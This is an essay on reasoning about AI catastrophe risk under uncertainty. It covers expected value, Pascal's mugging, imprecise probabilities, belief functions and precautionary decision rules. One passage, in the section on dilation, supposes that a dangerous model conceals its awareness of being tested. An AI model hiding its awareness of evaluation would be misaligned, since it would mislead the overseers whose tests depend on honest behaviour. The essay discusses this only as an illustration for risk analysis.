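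The two calculations are also connected, because spending on safety can change how long it is best to wait. Suppose the initial risk is 50%, and extra spending would raise the yearly cut in the risk from 10% to 50%. In Bostrom's model, the best wait before launch would fall from 9.4 to 3.9 years, and the risk at launch from 18.6% to 3.4%. Someone who wants the benefits of superintelligence quickly therefore has a strong reason to pay for safety research, but this argument and Jones's case for spending both fail if money can't speed up that research.

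People arguing about P(doom) often leave out these other quantities. Two people who agree that the risk is 10% can still disagree about launching superintelligence because only one expects it to cure ageing. They can also disagree about a research budget because only one thinks the research works.

### When tiny probabilities take over

Both calculations so far count only existing people. If we include everyone who might ever live, the numbers become so large that they can outweigh every other consideration. Häggström's essay quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point has an expected value at least a hundred times that of a million human lives. That implies at least 10¹⁶ future lives, or ten thousand trillion.

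With that many lives at stake, break-even analysis stops being useful. At $10 million per life, a programme that costs $1 billion has to save the equivalent of 100 lives to break even, which it would do by lowering the risk of extinction by one part in a hundred trillion (10¹⁴). Nobody can tell whether a programme would lower or raise the risk by that much. Advocates of speed could make the same kind of argument, because a halt might have a one-in-10¹⁴ chance of preventing a vast and happy future.

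A thought experiment called Pascal's mugging takes this to an extreme. A stranger asks you for $10 and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people if you refuse. You are almost certain that this is a lie. But however small a probability you give the threat, the stranger can name a number of victims so large that the expected harm of refusing outweighs the loss of $10. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that any chance of a gain, however small, is better than a certain large gain if the uncertain gain is vast enough. Someone who always maximises expected value and sets no limit on how valuable an outcome can be seems committed to this view.

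This is probably what most critics mean when they call concern about AI a Pascal's wager or a mugging.

### Discounting speculative estimates

One response is to keep expected value but change how people estimate it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He criticized, among others, people who thought that charities working to prevent extinction must be the best ones because any imaginable chance of success would be enough.

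Karnofsky starts with the example of online reviews. Most people would trust an average of 4.75 stars from 200 reviews more than 5 stars from three. The website BeerAdvocate ranks beers this way by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13, or about 3.97. A beer whose 200 reviews average 4.75 scores about 4.70. The less evidence there is for a rating, the closer this method moves it to the average.

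The same adjustment can apply to estimates of how much good an action does. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky. Suppose your experience of other actions gives you a prior shaped like a bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates the value of a new action at X, with a typical error of s, also on a bell curve. Weighting each by how precise it is gives

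adjusted value = X / (1 + s²)

If the estimate is 10 and the typical error is 1, the adjusted value is 5. If the typical error is 10, so that the true value could easily be 0 or 20, the adjusted value is about 0.1.

In a Pascal's mugging, the error is about as large as the claim itself, so the adjusted value is X / (1 + X²). A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so larger threats give less reason to pay. If we instead took the claim at face value and allowed a 99.99% chance that it is nonsense, a claim of one million would be worth 100, whereas Karnofsky's method makes it worth about one millionth.

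Karnofsky's result depends heavily on the prior. A bell curve has thin tails, meaning extreme values are almost impossible. The chance of a value more than ten standard deviations above the mean is less than one in 10²³, so someone with this prior is practically certain in advance that no action is that important. Yet a few actions, such as developing the smallpox vaccine, have probably done millions of times as much good as an ordinary kind act. The philosopher Toby Ord agreed with Karnofsky that people should adjust rough estimates, but replied in the comments that a prior of this shape is wrong for cases like the mugging.

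A small change to the prior can greatly change the result. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 actions follow Karnofsky's bell curve and one in 1,000 follows a much wider one, with a standard deviation of 1,000. The adjusted value of a claim of 1,000, with a typical error of 1,000, then rises from 0.001 to about 0.45, a roughly 450-fold increase with no change in the evidence. If the prior's tails were even thicker, the mugger's largest threats could become the most worrying again.

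Even people who accept thin tails have to decide how much the effectiveness of actions usually varies. Another reader, David Barry, took an estimate that a health charity saves a life for $100 and assumed that it came from the best 5% of estimates. A typical charity then saves a life for about $4,500 if the effectiveness of most such charities varies by a factor of 10,000, or about $260 if it varies by a factor of ten. Coverage Critic's *the optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) criticises using this kind of Bayesian correction to fix over-optimistic estimates. A "wrong-way reduction" replaces a hard problem with a harder one, and choosing the right prior for the value of preventing extinction is at least as hard as estimating that value directly.

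GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* goes further and argues that an estimate with weaker support should count for less even after someone has tried to adjust for that weakness. This is sensible if the adjustment may itself be mistaken, as it may well be when the prior is a guess. Otherwise, the extra discount penalises the estimate twice for the same uncertainty.

Karnofsky did not think people could usually make these adjustments with a formula. He relied on rules of thumb, such as asking for more evidence before making a bigger sacrifice and trusting a conclusion more when several unrelated arguments support it. These rules fit AI policy quite well because they would let a government fund safety tests on modest evidence but require much more evidence before it banned a technology.

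### Whether concern about AI is a mugging

Advocates of caution answer the charge of Pascal's mugging by pointing out that a risk of 1% is not tiny. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that many people put the chance of extinction from AI at about 10%. Most homeowners insure against fire without being thought fanatical, though far fewer than one house in a hundred burns down each year. The case for caution also doesn't depend on counting trillions of future people. Jones's simplest calculation values only existing lives, and at a risk of 1% it supports considerable spending if the spending is effective enough.

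A critic can reply that what counts is the chance that an action makes a difference, which is much smaller than the chance of catastrophe. A $1,000 donation to safety research might lower the risk by one in a trillion at best. But the donation funds a small share of a larger programme, and it makes sense to evaluate the programme as a whole. If a million people each gave $1,000 and together lowered the risk by one in a million, they would save an expected 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. Similarly, towns build flood walls even though any one brick is very unlikely to save anyone. Evaluating the programme still requires an estimate of what it would achieve, however many donors share its cost.

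A better reply for the critic is to question where the 1% comes from. A mugger could claim a 1% chance of having magic powers, and choosing a modest, round number would not make the claim more believable. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 1% only because they cannot rule it out is doing much the same thing. Unlike the mugger, they have some support for their estimate if it reflects reasons that would have been different in a safer world, such as how AI systems behave in tests or how fast safety research is progressing, though these reasons are weak.

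The charge of Pascal's mugging is therefore justified against people who start with the size of the stakes and then look for a probability to match, but not against people who have some evidence for a risk of around 1% and propose a measure that would be worthwhile at that level. Many people are in neither position, because they think the risk could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10% and have no good reason to pick a single number. The probability at which most serious measures would break even lies within that range.

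## Describing ignorance without a single probability

Someone who thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10% would probably name a number in between if a pollster insisted, but it is less clear that any single number describes what they think. For example, a person might have seen one coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and know only that a second coin came from a magician's drawer. Most people would give heads a credence of 50% for either coin. Their evidence strongly supports that figure for the first coin, but for the second they merely have no reason to favour one side.

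The economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of evidence behind a probability its weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains that new evidence adds weight whether it raises or lowers the probability. A credence of 50% doesn't show how much weight is behind it.

People who think single credences are enough reply that the weight of evidence is reflected in how easily a credence changes. By Laplace's rule, one more head would raise the credence from 50% to 50.5% for the tested coin, and from 50% to 67% for the conjuror's. But this difference doesn't justify the common preference for betting on the tested coin now, because both bets have the same expected value, and anyone who simply maximises expected value should be indifferent between them.

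### Knight's distinction and Ellsberg's urn

In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, as in roulette, from what is now called Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can attach a well-founded probability to the outcomes. *Knightian uncertainty*, a paper on decision theory and regulation, describes people who can list five bad outcomes of a course of action but know little or nothing about how likely each one is. The paper treats such uncertainty as real and potentially relevant to AI. Knight didn't deny that people make estimates in these cases, and P(doom) is one such estimate. The dispute is over whether a rational person has to treat the estimate like the odds at a roulette table.

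In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that suggest many people do not. An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one marble, and each of these bets pays the same prize:

- Bet 1 wins if the marble is red.
- Bet 2 wins if it is blue.
- Bet 3 wins if it is red or yellow.
- Bet 4 wins if it is blue or yellow.

Many people prefer Bet 1 to Bet 2, because they know 30 marbles win. They also prefer Bet 4 to Bet 3, because they know 60 marbles win. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the three colours. Someone who maximises expected value and prefers Bet 1 to Bet 2 must think that r > b. If they also prefer Bet 4 to Bet 3, they must think that b + y > r + y, so b > r. No probabilities satisfy both conditions.

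Experimenters have often found this pattern, though some later studies suggest it is less common than people assume. It may simply reflect a sensible habit of suspicion, since in ordinary life a stranger who offers a bet on an urn may know what is in it. The experiments don't show how people ought to choose. But the choices don't look foolish, and many philosophers and statisticians would like a theory that allows them.

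### Credal sets

A credal set is a set of probabilities that represents a state of belief when no single number is justified. It is like a committee whose members each have precise credences. For Ellsberg's urn, every member gives red 1/3. Their credences for blue range from 0 to 2/3, and each member's credences for blue and yellow add up to 2/3. Someone who dislikes wide ranges can choose Bets 1 and 4 without contradiction, because the committee agrees about the chance of winning either. Every member's credence is about 50% for the tested coin, but their credences for the conjuror's coin are spread out.

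Credal sets can also arise from precise credences. Suppose someone is 70% confident that superintelligence will arrive by 2100 and 50% confident that nobody will have solved alignment by then, but has no idea how the two are related. The chance of both could be as high as 50% or as low as 20%, since the two credences add up to 120% and must overlap by at least 20%. Choosing one figure in that range means assuming a relationship for which this person has no evidence.

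When evidence arrives, each member updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose the members' credences in catastrophe run from 0.1% to 10%, and an experimental result has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favor of catastrophe. The lowest odds rise from 1:999 to 5:999 and the highest from 1:9 to 5:9, so the new range is about 0.5% to 36%. An equally strong result in the other direction, with a ratio of 1/5, would give about 0.02% to 2%.

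A wide range of probabilities can result from conflicting evidence as well as from a lack of evidence. If one reliable witness reports that a coin favours heads and another reports that it favours tails, the committee may be as divided as it would be with no witnesses.

### Why total ignorance never ends

Someone whose credal set for the risk from AI includes every probability between 0 and 1 can never learn anything about that risk, though this starting point may seem modest. This problem is called belief inertia, and it is easy to prove with odds.

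Suppose the set contains every credence strictly between 0 and 1, and the evidence so far has a combined likelihood ratio of L, which can be any positive number. Choose any posterior odds, t. The set contains a member whose prior odds were t/L, and Bayes' rule takes that member to

L × (t/L) = t

If a set of credences includes every value between 0 and 1, updating on inconclusive evidence leaves its range unchanged. For example, if the evidence favours catastrophe by a million to one, a credence that began at 50% rises above 99.999%, but one that began at about one in a billion rises only to 0.1%.

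The statistician Peter Walley accepted this result. He thought complete ignorance was a trivial state, seldom useful in practice, and that people could learn normally from a state close to it. For example, if the members start between 1% and 99%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 takes all of them to at least 99%. But this means choosing limits instead of a single prior, and the choice matters a great deal. If the lowest member starts at one in a million, the same evidence leaves a range from 1% to nearly 100%.

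Another proposal is to drop from the set any probability function that gave a very low probability to what actually happened. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that belief inertia is quite general for people who admit every credence compatible with their evidence. Seamus Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that a large class of credal sets avoids it. A sceptic about AI risk can avoid it by ruling out the most extreme credences, but then has to justify the cutoff.

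### When learning widens the range

The philosopher Roger White described a stranger difficulty, called dilation. A friend takes a claim you know nothing about and writes it on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The friend also paints over the coin's own markings so that you can't tell which side is heads. Before the toss, your credence in heads is exactly 50%. The coin lands with the claim facing up. It landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so your credence in heads must now equal your credence in the claim, which covers the whole range from 0 to 1. Your credence in heads would have spread over the same range if the denial had landed face up.

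White found this absurd, because the writing seems to give you no evidence about how the coin fell. The Stanford entry gives a good reply, which is to imagine a group of people with different precise credences in the claim. They all start at 50% for heads, and after seeing the coin they disagree, though none of them has made a mistake. The writing is irrelevant only to someone whose credence in the claim was exactly 50%.

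The same thing can happen with safety tests. Suppose a researcher is 20% confident that a model is dangerous, and checks whether it mentions that it might be in a test. Safe models do so half the time. A dangerous one might do so 75% of the time, because it watches for tests, or only 25%, because it hides what it notices, and the researcher cannot say which is more likely. Whether or not the model mentions the test, the researcher's credence spreads from 20% to a range of 11% to 27%, because the researcher doesn't know whether the result is evidence of danger or of safety.

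Dilation may still give someone a reason to decline free information, because learning it would widen their range of probabilities. Someone with precise credences has no such reason, since free information never makes their decisions worse on average. Bradley and Steele's *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation* examines whether a different updating rule, or a limit on which sets of probabilities are reasonable, would help.

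### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that perfectly rational people always have single credences, which he calls sharp, and never credal sets. He admits that the opposite view is tempting. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. It seems silly to say you should be 54% confident that the next object will be toothpaste, and natural to give a range.

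Now suppose your credence in rain tomorrow is a range from 10% to 80%. Someone offers you two bets, one straight after the other, and tells you about both in advance:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not.

Bet A has a positive expected value if the chance of rain is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%. Your range extends well past both thresholds, so it seems reasonable to refuse either bet. But refusing both gets you nothing, while accepting both guarantees you $5. Nobody with a sharp credence would refuse both, because their credence would have to be both above 60% and below 40%.

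Elga considers several rules that would forbid refusing both bets. One is to bet as if your credence were the midpoint of the range, 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45 to you, and anyone who finds a credence of exactly 45% suspicious should find that price suspicious too. Another rule is to plan to accept Bet B once you have refused Bet A. Elga objects that when Bet B arrives, its consequences are the same as if nobody had offered Bet A, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.

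In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that Elga assumes too much about how a rational person handles a series of choices. Every member of your committee prefers taking both bets to taking neither, so you can see at the start that the pair is worth having, whatever you think of each bet separately. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes that his argument does not rule out one cautious decision rule, though people who follow it will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information.

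Elga's argument is a useful warning about policy, though it does not refute credal sets. Suppose a safety programme does good if AI is dangerous, a programme to speed up medical uses does good if AI is safe, and the two together are worth their cost either way. A government that rejects each in turn because nobody knows the risk makes the mistake Elga describes.

The person who posted *subjective probabilities should be sharp* on an effective altruism forum in 2026 uses Elga's conclusion to dismiss a broader worry, that people are too unaware of the consequences of their actions to have any impartial reason to prefer one action to another. Elga's argument gives this dismissal limited support, because it requires a rational person to have some sharp credence but, as Elga says explicitly, does not require everyone with the same evidence to have the same one. Two people with the same evidence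 could have credences of 0.1% and 50% and both meet the requirement.

### Belief and Plausibility

A credal set does not separately represent how much evidence supports each side. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends a method that does. The method comes from work by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer in the 1960s and 1970s.

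Lohn imagines a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its sides, and one has a star while two are blank. At least one side in six has a star, so your Belief in a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Capital letters distinguish these technical terms from the ordinary words. If you assumed that the hidden sides were like the ones you had seen, you would put the probability of a star at 1/3.

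In general, as *XU-RS* (2026) sets out, one divides a total of 1 among sets of possible answers, and a share given to a set need not be divided among its members. Belief in a claim is the sum of the shares on sets that lie wholly within it. Plausibility is the sum of the shares on sets that overlap it. With only two possible answers, catastrophe and no catastrophe, this reduces to three numbers: support for catastrophe (C), support against it (N) and ignorance (I). They add up to 1, and

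Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

The method suits evidence that may be worthless. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The accusation gives 0.8 support for his guilt. The remaining 0.2 counts as ignorance, not as support for his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still happen to be right.

Lohn applies this to the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics and "concerned" forecasters, whose median estimates of the risk were 0.1% and 25%. To get a probability from a triplet, Lohn ignores I and divides C by C + N. The two groups could then have had these triplets:

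| Group | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | C / (C + N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

Lohn raises the mathematical possibility that the groups have the same Belief in catastrophe and differ only about how much evidence there is against it and how much they do not know. Lohn doubts that this describes them, since the concerned forecasters gave positive reasons for alarm, but nobody asked the groups the questions that would settle it. Lohn wants policymakers to start asking how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

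Risk scientists have a simpler method with a similar purpose. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes rating the strength of the knowledge behind a probability, which helps decision-makers judge, for example, whether to gather more data before deciding.

### Combining two experts

Suppose two experts with independent evidence put catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If each counts the remainder as support for safety, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying the shares gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 where both support catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 where both support safety. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one supports catastrophe and the other supports safety.

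Under Dempster's rule, an analyst discards the conflict and divides everything else by 1 − 0.29, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Under Ronald Yager's rule, the analyst counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. The results differ because Dempster's rule treats contradictory combinations as impossible, while Yager's treats them as a sign that the experts know less than their triplets imply.

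The meaning of "15%" matters even more than the choice of rule. The experts might have meant that the rest was ignorance, or the analyst might consider them only 30% reliable and move 70% of each triplet into ignorance. Lohn works out all three cases:

| What happens to the rest of each expert's confidence | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| It supports safety | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
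| It supports safety | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| It is ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Experts are 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Experts are 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

The 4.2% in the top row is suspect. Bayes' rule gives that figure if both experts started from a prior of 50%, which makes their estimates of 15% and 20% evidence against catastrophe. If they both started at 1% instead, and independent evidence raised them to 15% and 20%, their likelihood ratios are about 17.5 and 24.75, and combining both with the 1% prior gives about 81%. (This calculation is not in Lohn's brief.) The same two estimates can therefore justify alarm or reassurance, depending on the experts' priors.

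Both rules also assume that the experts' opinions are independent, which is rare among people who have read the same papers about AI. For experts who disagree about shared evidence, Lohn recommends a kind of average called logarithmic pooling. For the two experts with 30% reliability, logarithmic pooling gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7].

### Turning a triplet back into a probability

A decision-maker who wants to calculate an expected value still needs a probability. Take the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which Lohn uses to show how a forecaster could say 25% while having hardly any evidence. By Lohn's formula,

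0.001 / (0.001 + 0.003) = 25%

But there is another established method, which Philippe Smets proposed for making decisions. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) calls the result the pignistic probability. It divides each undivided share equally among the possibilities in its set:

0.001 + 0.996 / 2 = 49.9%

The same state of knowledge therefore gives 25% under Lohn's formula or about 50% under an even split of the ignorance. Lohn's formula assumes that the missing evidence would resemble the little evidence available, and moving one more thousandth of support from ignorance to catastrophe would raise the result to 40%. That change barely affects the even split, but the even split applies the principle of indifference and shares its weakness, because the result depends on how one lists the possibilities. If extinction and a permanent loss of human control count as two kinds of catastrophe, catastrophe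 gets two-thirds of the ignorance and its probability rises to about 66%.

A high Plausibility may show only that nobody has looked for evidence against a claim. For example, the claim that the number of ducks is even has a Plausibility of 100% because nobody has evidence against it. High Plausibility can therefore mislead if it motivates more aggressive policy, as Lohn suggests it might.

Lohn concedes much of this. The rules for combining evidence can give varied and even paradoxical results, and no rule is right for every case. Asking experts for Belief and Plausibility is still an attempt to "quantify the unknowable". The answers might be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. They might also be more accurate, if it is easier to judge an expert's reliability than the truth of what the expert predicts. Lohn mainly aims to describe and communicate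 risk better, and the two extra questions help with that even if nobody does the calculations.

### Pearl's criticism

Lohn cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the method, as agreeing that it offers a rich language for describing evidence. Pearl does praise it in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), but he also argues that the available ways of combining evidence can't make use of that richness, and that simpler methods compete with them.

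Pearl's central objection is that Belief measures the chance that the evidence proves a claim, when we usually want the chance that the claim is true. In one of his examples, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich. Peter will toss a fair coin to guess which, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's chance of winning is 50%. But his Belief in winning is 0, because while the filling is unknown, neither heads nor tails proves that he wins. Learning the filling would raise his Belief to 1/2, whether it is ham or turkey. Someone who made decisions by Belief might therefore pay to learn the filling, even though knowing it doesn't change Paul's chance of winning.

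Dempster's rule can also hide ignorance. In *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions*, a message to other researchers, Pearl (1999) warned that Belief and Plausibility may be equal even when an important piece of information is missing, which gives a false impression that the evidence is complete.

Pearl saw a more modest use for triplets, as a way to collect evidence before converting it into a likelihood ratio. The ratio is the Plausibility of the claim divided by the Plausibility of its denial. For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] this is 0.997/0.999, or about 0.998, so a prior of 1% or 50% barely changes. Someone with almost no evidence should surely stay close to their prior, but neither Lohn's formula nor the even split gives this result for every prior.

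Under the conversion, the sceptics' triplet has a likelihood ratio of about 1/2, and the concerned group's has a ratio of almost exactly 1. To end at 0.1% and 25% respectively, the groups would have had to start at about 0.2% and 25%. Nearly all of their disagreement would then be about priors, which Lohn's two questions do not cover.

### Talking past each other

Disagreements about AI can also come from different ways of reporting probabilities. The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes two in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023). Some people report the probability their model of the world implies. Others first adjust it for flaws and gaps in the model that they can't identify. Someone who cannot imagine humans and aliens cooperating might put the probability of cooperation near 0 using the first approach, and at 10% or 30% using the second.

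In Ngo's example, one person gives a 90% chance of an AI catastrophe and explains that they see very few ways to survive. A second person, who assumes that the 90% already allows for unknown gaps, answers that nobody can forecast the future that well. They then argue about forecasting instead of discussing the ways to survive. Ngo advises people to describe their model ("I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive") and, when they give a number, to explain how they treated unknown gaps.

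A fuller answer would give separate percentages for true, false and Knightian uncertainty, much like Lohn's triplet. Ngo writes that in practice people often add the uncertain part to "false" because they assume the other side has to prove its case. Two people with the same three percentages can therefore report different risks if they disagree about who has the burden of proof. If both rate the claim of catastrophe as 20% true, 10% false and 70% uncertain, the one who thinks danger needs proof will report a 20% risk, and the one who thinks safety needs proof will report 90%.

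Some of these disputes are real disagreements. One commenter on Ngo's post argued that being unable to predict when or how powerful AI will arrive made them more pessimistic, because it is hard to make a system safe without knowing such basic things about it. Another thought that Cowen and Yudkowsky disagree about how to reason in such cases, and that better phrasing would not reconcile them.

Narayanan and Kapoor follow a stricter norm than either of Ngo's, since they would keep probability estimates of AI extinction out of policy. Someone who always gives a number can hear their refusal as a claim that the risk is tiny. They, in turn, can hear "10%" as a claim to have measured something, when the speaker may only have meant that the risk is too high to ignore.

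## Choosing between strategies when probabilities cannot be settled

People who can't agree on a probability can often still agree that one policy is worse than another. In an invented example, a government has to decide whether to let companies go ahead with much more capable AI systems, slow them down so that testers can examine each system first, or halt development. The losses are also invented and in arbitrary units, so they don't show which policy is best in reality.

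| Strategy | Loss if AI proves dangerous | Loss if AI proves safe | Expected loss at a 1% risk | Expected loss at a 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 100 | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| Slow down and test | 35 | 4 | 4.3 | 13.3 |
| Halt | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Slowing AI development can still end badly, because testers miss some dangers. Halting it gives up the same benefits whether or not AI would have been dangerous.

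If p is the probability that AI is dangerous, the expected loss is 100p for going ahead, 35p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 31p, for slowing down, and 20 for a halt. Break-even analysis gives two thresholds:

- Going ahead and slowing down are equally good when 100p = 4 + 31p, so p = 4/69, or about 5.8%.
- Slowing down and halting are equally good when 4 + 31p = 20, so p = 16/31, or about 51.6%.

The government should go ahead if the risk is below 5.8%, halt if it is above 51.6%, and slow down in between. An adviser who puts the risk at 10% and one who puts it at 40% should both recommend slowing down, so they don't need to settle whose estimate is right.

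Suppose the advisers agree only that the risk is between 1% and 30%, and the government represents its belief by this whole range, called a credal set, rather than by a single number. Slowing down is better than a halt at every probability in the range, so the government can reject a halt without settling the probability. It can't choose between the other two strategies in this way, because going ahead is better below 5.8% and slowing down is better above it.

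The third premise of the sceptical argument is therefore too strong if it means that a rational choice always needs a single probability. But the government did need to know the losses and the limits on the probability. An advocate of speed might say that the loss from slowing down would be 15 instead of 4, because people would die waiting for cures. Going ahead would then be best up to a risk of about 19%, but a halt would be best above 25%, because the loss from slowing down would be nearly as large as the loss from stopping.

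Decision theorists disagree about which options a credal set leaves open. Under a rule called E-admissibility, an option survives if at least one probability in the set makes it the best of all. Under maximality, which is more lenient, it survives unless some single alternative beats it at every probability in the set. The rules agree about the government's choice, but Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives an example in which they differ. A coin's chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%, and the options include these four:

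- 4 if it lands heads, nothing if tails
- nothing if heads, 4 if tails
- 3 if heads, 2 if tails
- 2.35 either way

The sure 2.35 is never the best option. The bet on tails beats it when heads is unlikely, and the third bet beats it otherwise. But no single bet beats it across the whole range of probabilities, so it is permissible under maximality but not under E-admissibility. A compromise policy may likewise be nobody's first choice but hard to reject in favour of any one alternative.

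### Rules for choosing among the survivors

The simplest rule is to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, which decision theorists call maximin. The worst possible loss is 100 from going ahead, 35 from slowing down and 20 from halting, so a government that follows the rule will halt. The rule requires no probabilities, only a list of possible outcomes and a ranking of them.

That is also the rule's weakness. Suppose the loss from a halt were 34 instead of 20. The government would still halt, even if it were 99% sure that AI was safe. It would lose 30 units more than by slowing down if AI turned out to be safe, and only one unit less if AI turned out to be dangerous. The choice also depends on which outcomes are listed. If someone points out that a halt might start a war with a loss of 101, the halt goes from the best option to the worst, however unlikely the war is.

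One can soften the rule by taking a weighted average of each option's worst and best outcomes, a method the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Hurwicz criterion. If w is the weight on the worst outcome, going ahead scores 100w, slowing down scores 4 + 31w and halting scores 20. These are the expected-loss formulas with w in place of p, so in this example choosing a degree of pessimism is in effect choosing a probability.

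One rule that does use the credal set is to choose the option whose worst expected loss within the set is smallest. The worst expected losses are 30 for going ahead, 13.3 for slowing down and 20 for halting, so the government slows down. The rule relies on the ends of the range being well chosen, because the most alarming probability in the set determines the choice. If one adviser persuades the others to extend the range to 60%, the worst expected loss from slowing down rises to 22.6 and the government halts, even if every other adviser thinks the risk is about 2%. In the coin example, the same rule selects the sure 2.35, which is not the best choice under any probability in the range. Troffaes also points out that the rule usually yields one answer even in complete ignorance. This is convenient for a minister, but no evidence then supports the answer.

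The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two ways to keep an extreme probability from determining the decision. One is to rate how reliable each probability is and ignore those below a chosen standard. The other is to average the expected loss at one's best estimate with the worst expected loss, giving the best estimate more weight the more one trusts it. Under the second method, if the government's best estimate is 3%, it should go ahead only if it gives that estimate at least 90% of the weight. This probably describes many people's hesitation better than any single credence does, because they think the risk is small but don't trust their own estimate enough to act on it.

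A third rule is to minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is the loss one suffers minus the smallest loss one could have had. If AI is dangerous, the best choice is to halt, so the regret is 80 for going ahead and 15 for slowing down. If AI is safe, the best choice is to go ahead, so the regret is 4 for slowing down and 20 for halting. The largest possible regret is therefore 80 for going ahead, 15 for slowing down and 20 for halting, so under this rule the government slows down.

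Minimizing the largest regret assumes that options should be judged by how much better one could have done, which makes the answer depend on options nobody wants. Suppose an official suggests destroying every advanced chip factory, with a loss of 10 if AI is dangerous and 60 if it is safe. This is the worst option at every probability of danger from 1% to 30%, but the best if AI does turn out to be dangerous. Adding it therefore raises the largest regret from slowing down to 25, while the largest regret from halting stays at 20. The government then switches from slowing down to halting because of a proposal it has rejected.

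*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons people may have for concentrating on the worst case. Some may think they cannot give the outcomes sharp probabilities and should therefore assume unfavourable ones. Others may know the probabilities and still give bad outcomes extra weight. Better evidence would satisfy only the first group. If research established that the risk was exactly 3%, someone who had worried only about the missing probability would go ahead, because the expected loss from doing so is 3, compared with 4.9 for slowing down.

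The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory allows the other attitude. In one version, a person squares the probability of avoiding an option's worst outcome before using it as a weight. A 97% chance of safety then counts as about 94%, going ahead scores 5.9, and slowing down scores 5.8. The break-even risk falls from 5.8% to about 2.9%. Two people can therefore agree on the losses and a precise probability but still reasonably disagree about whether to slow down.

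### The precautionary principle

Governments have a more familiar rule for acting under uncertainty, the precautionary principle. In its weak form, uncertainty is not a reason to put off precautions. The 1992 Rio Declaration applies this to cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In the example, the weak form answers an official who wants to go ahead simply because nobody has proved that AI is dangerous. It doesn't establish that the government should slow down, because officials would still have to compare costs and benefits to judge whether slowing down is cost-effective.

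The strong form of the precautionary principle requires people who want to do something potentially dangerous to show that it is safe, and it requires regulators to step in even if nobody can show that serious harm is likely. Under this principle, companies could not go ahead whether the risk was 30% or 0.1%.

The best-known objection is in Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), which rejects the strong form because it "leads in no direction at all". Every option creates some risk, including regulation and inaction, so a regulator who applied the principle evenly would have to forbid them all. In the example, nobody can rule out that a halt would leave a disease uncured that AI would have cured. People who use the strong principle to support a halt usually apply it only to the new technology and not to the halt. Sunstein does accept that it can make sense to spend money to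 prevent a small chance of complete disaster, as people do to prevent terrorism.

Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the principle shifts the burden of proof without requiring anyone to eliminate all risk or ignore trade-offs. Its main benefit is that firms have to study the dangers of their products before the harm occurs. This is a good reply to the charge that the principle leads to paralysis. The principle would support slowing AI development to test systems rather than halting it indefinitely, provided that a developer could meet the safety standard. If no possible test could satisfy the regulator, the burden of proof would amount to a ban.

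The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a middle course in 2006. He argued that precaution means following the worst-outcome rule, but only under conditions he took largely from John Rawls:

- The decision-makers lack reliable information about probabilities.
- They care little about what they might gain above the minimum that the rule guarantees.
- The alternatives have outcomes they cannot accept.
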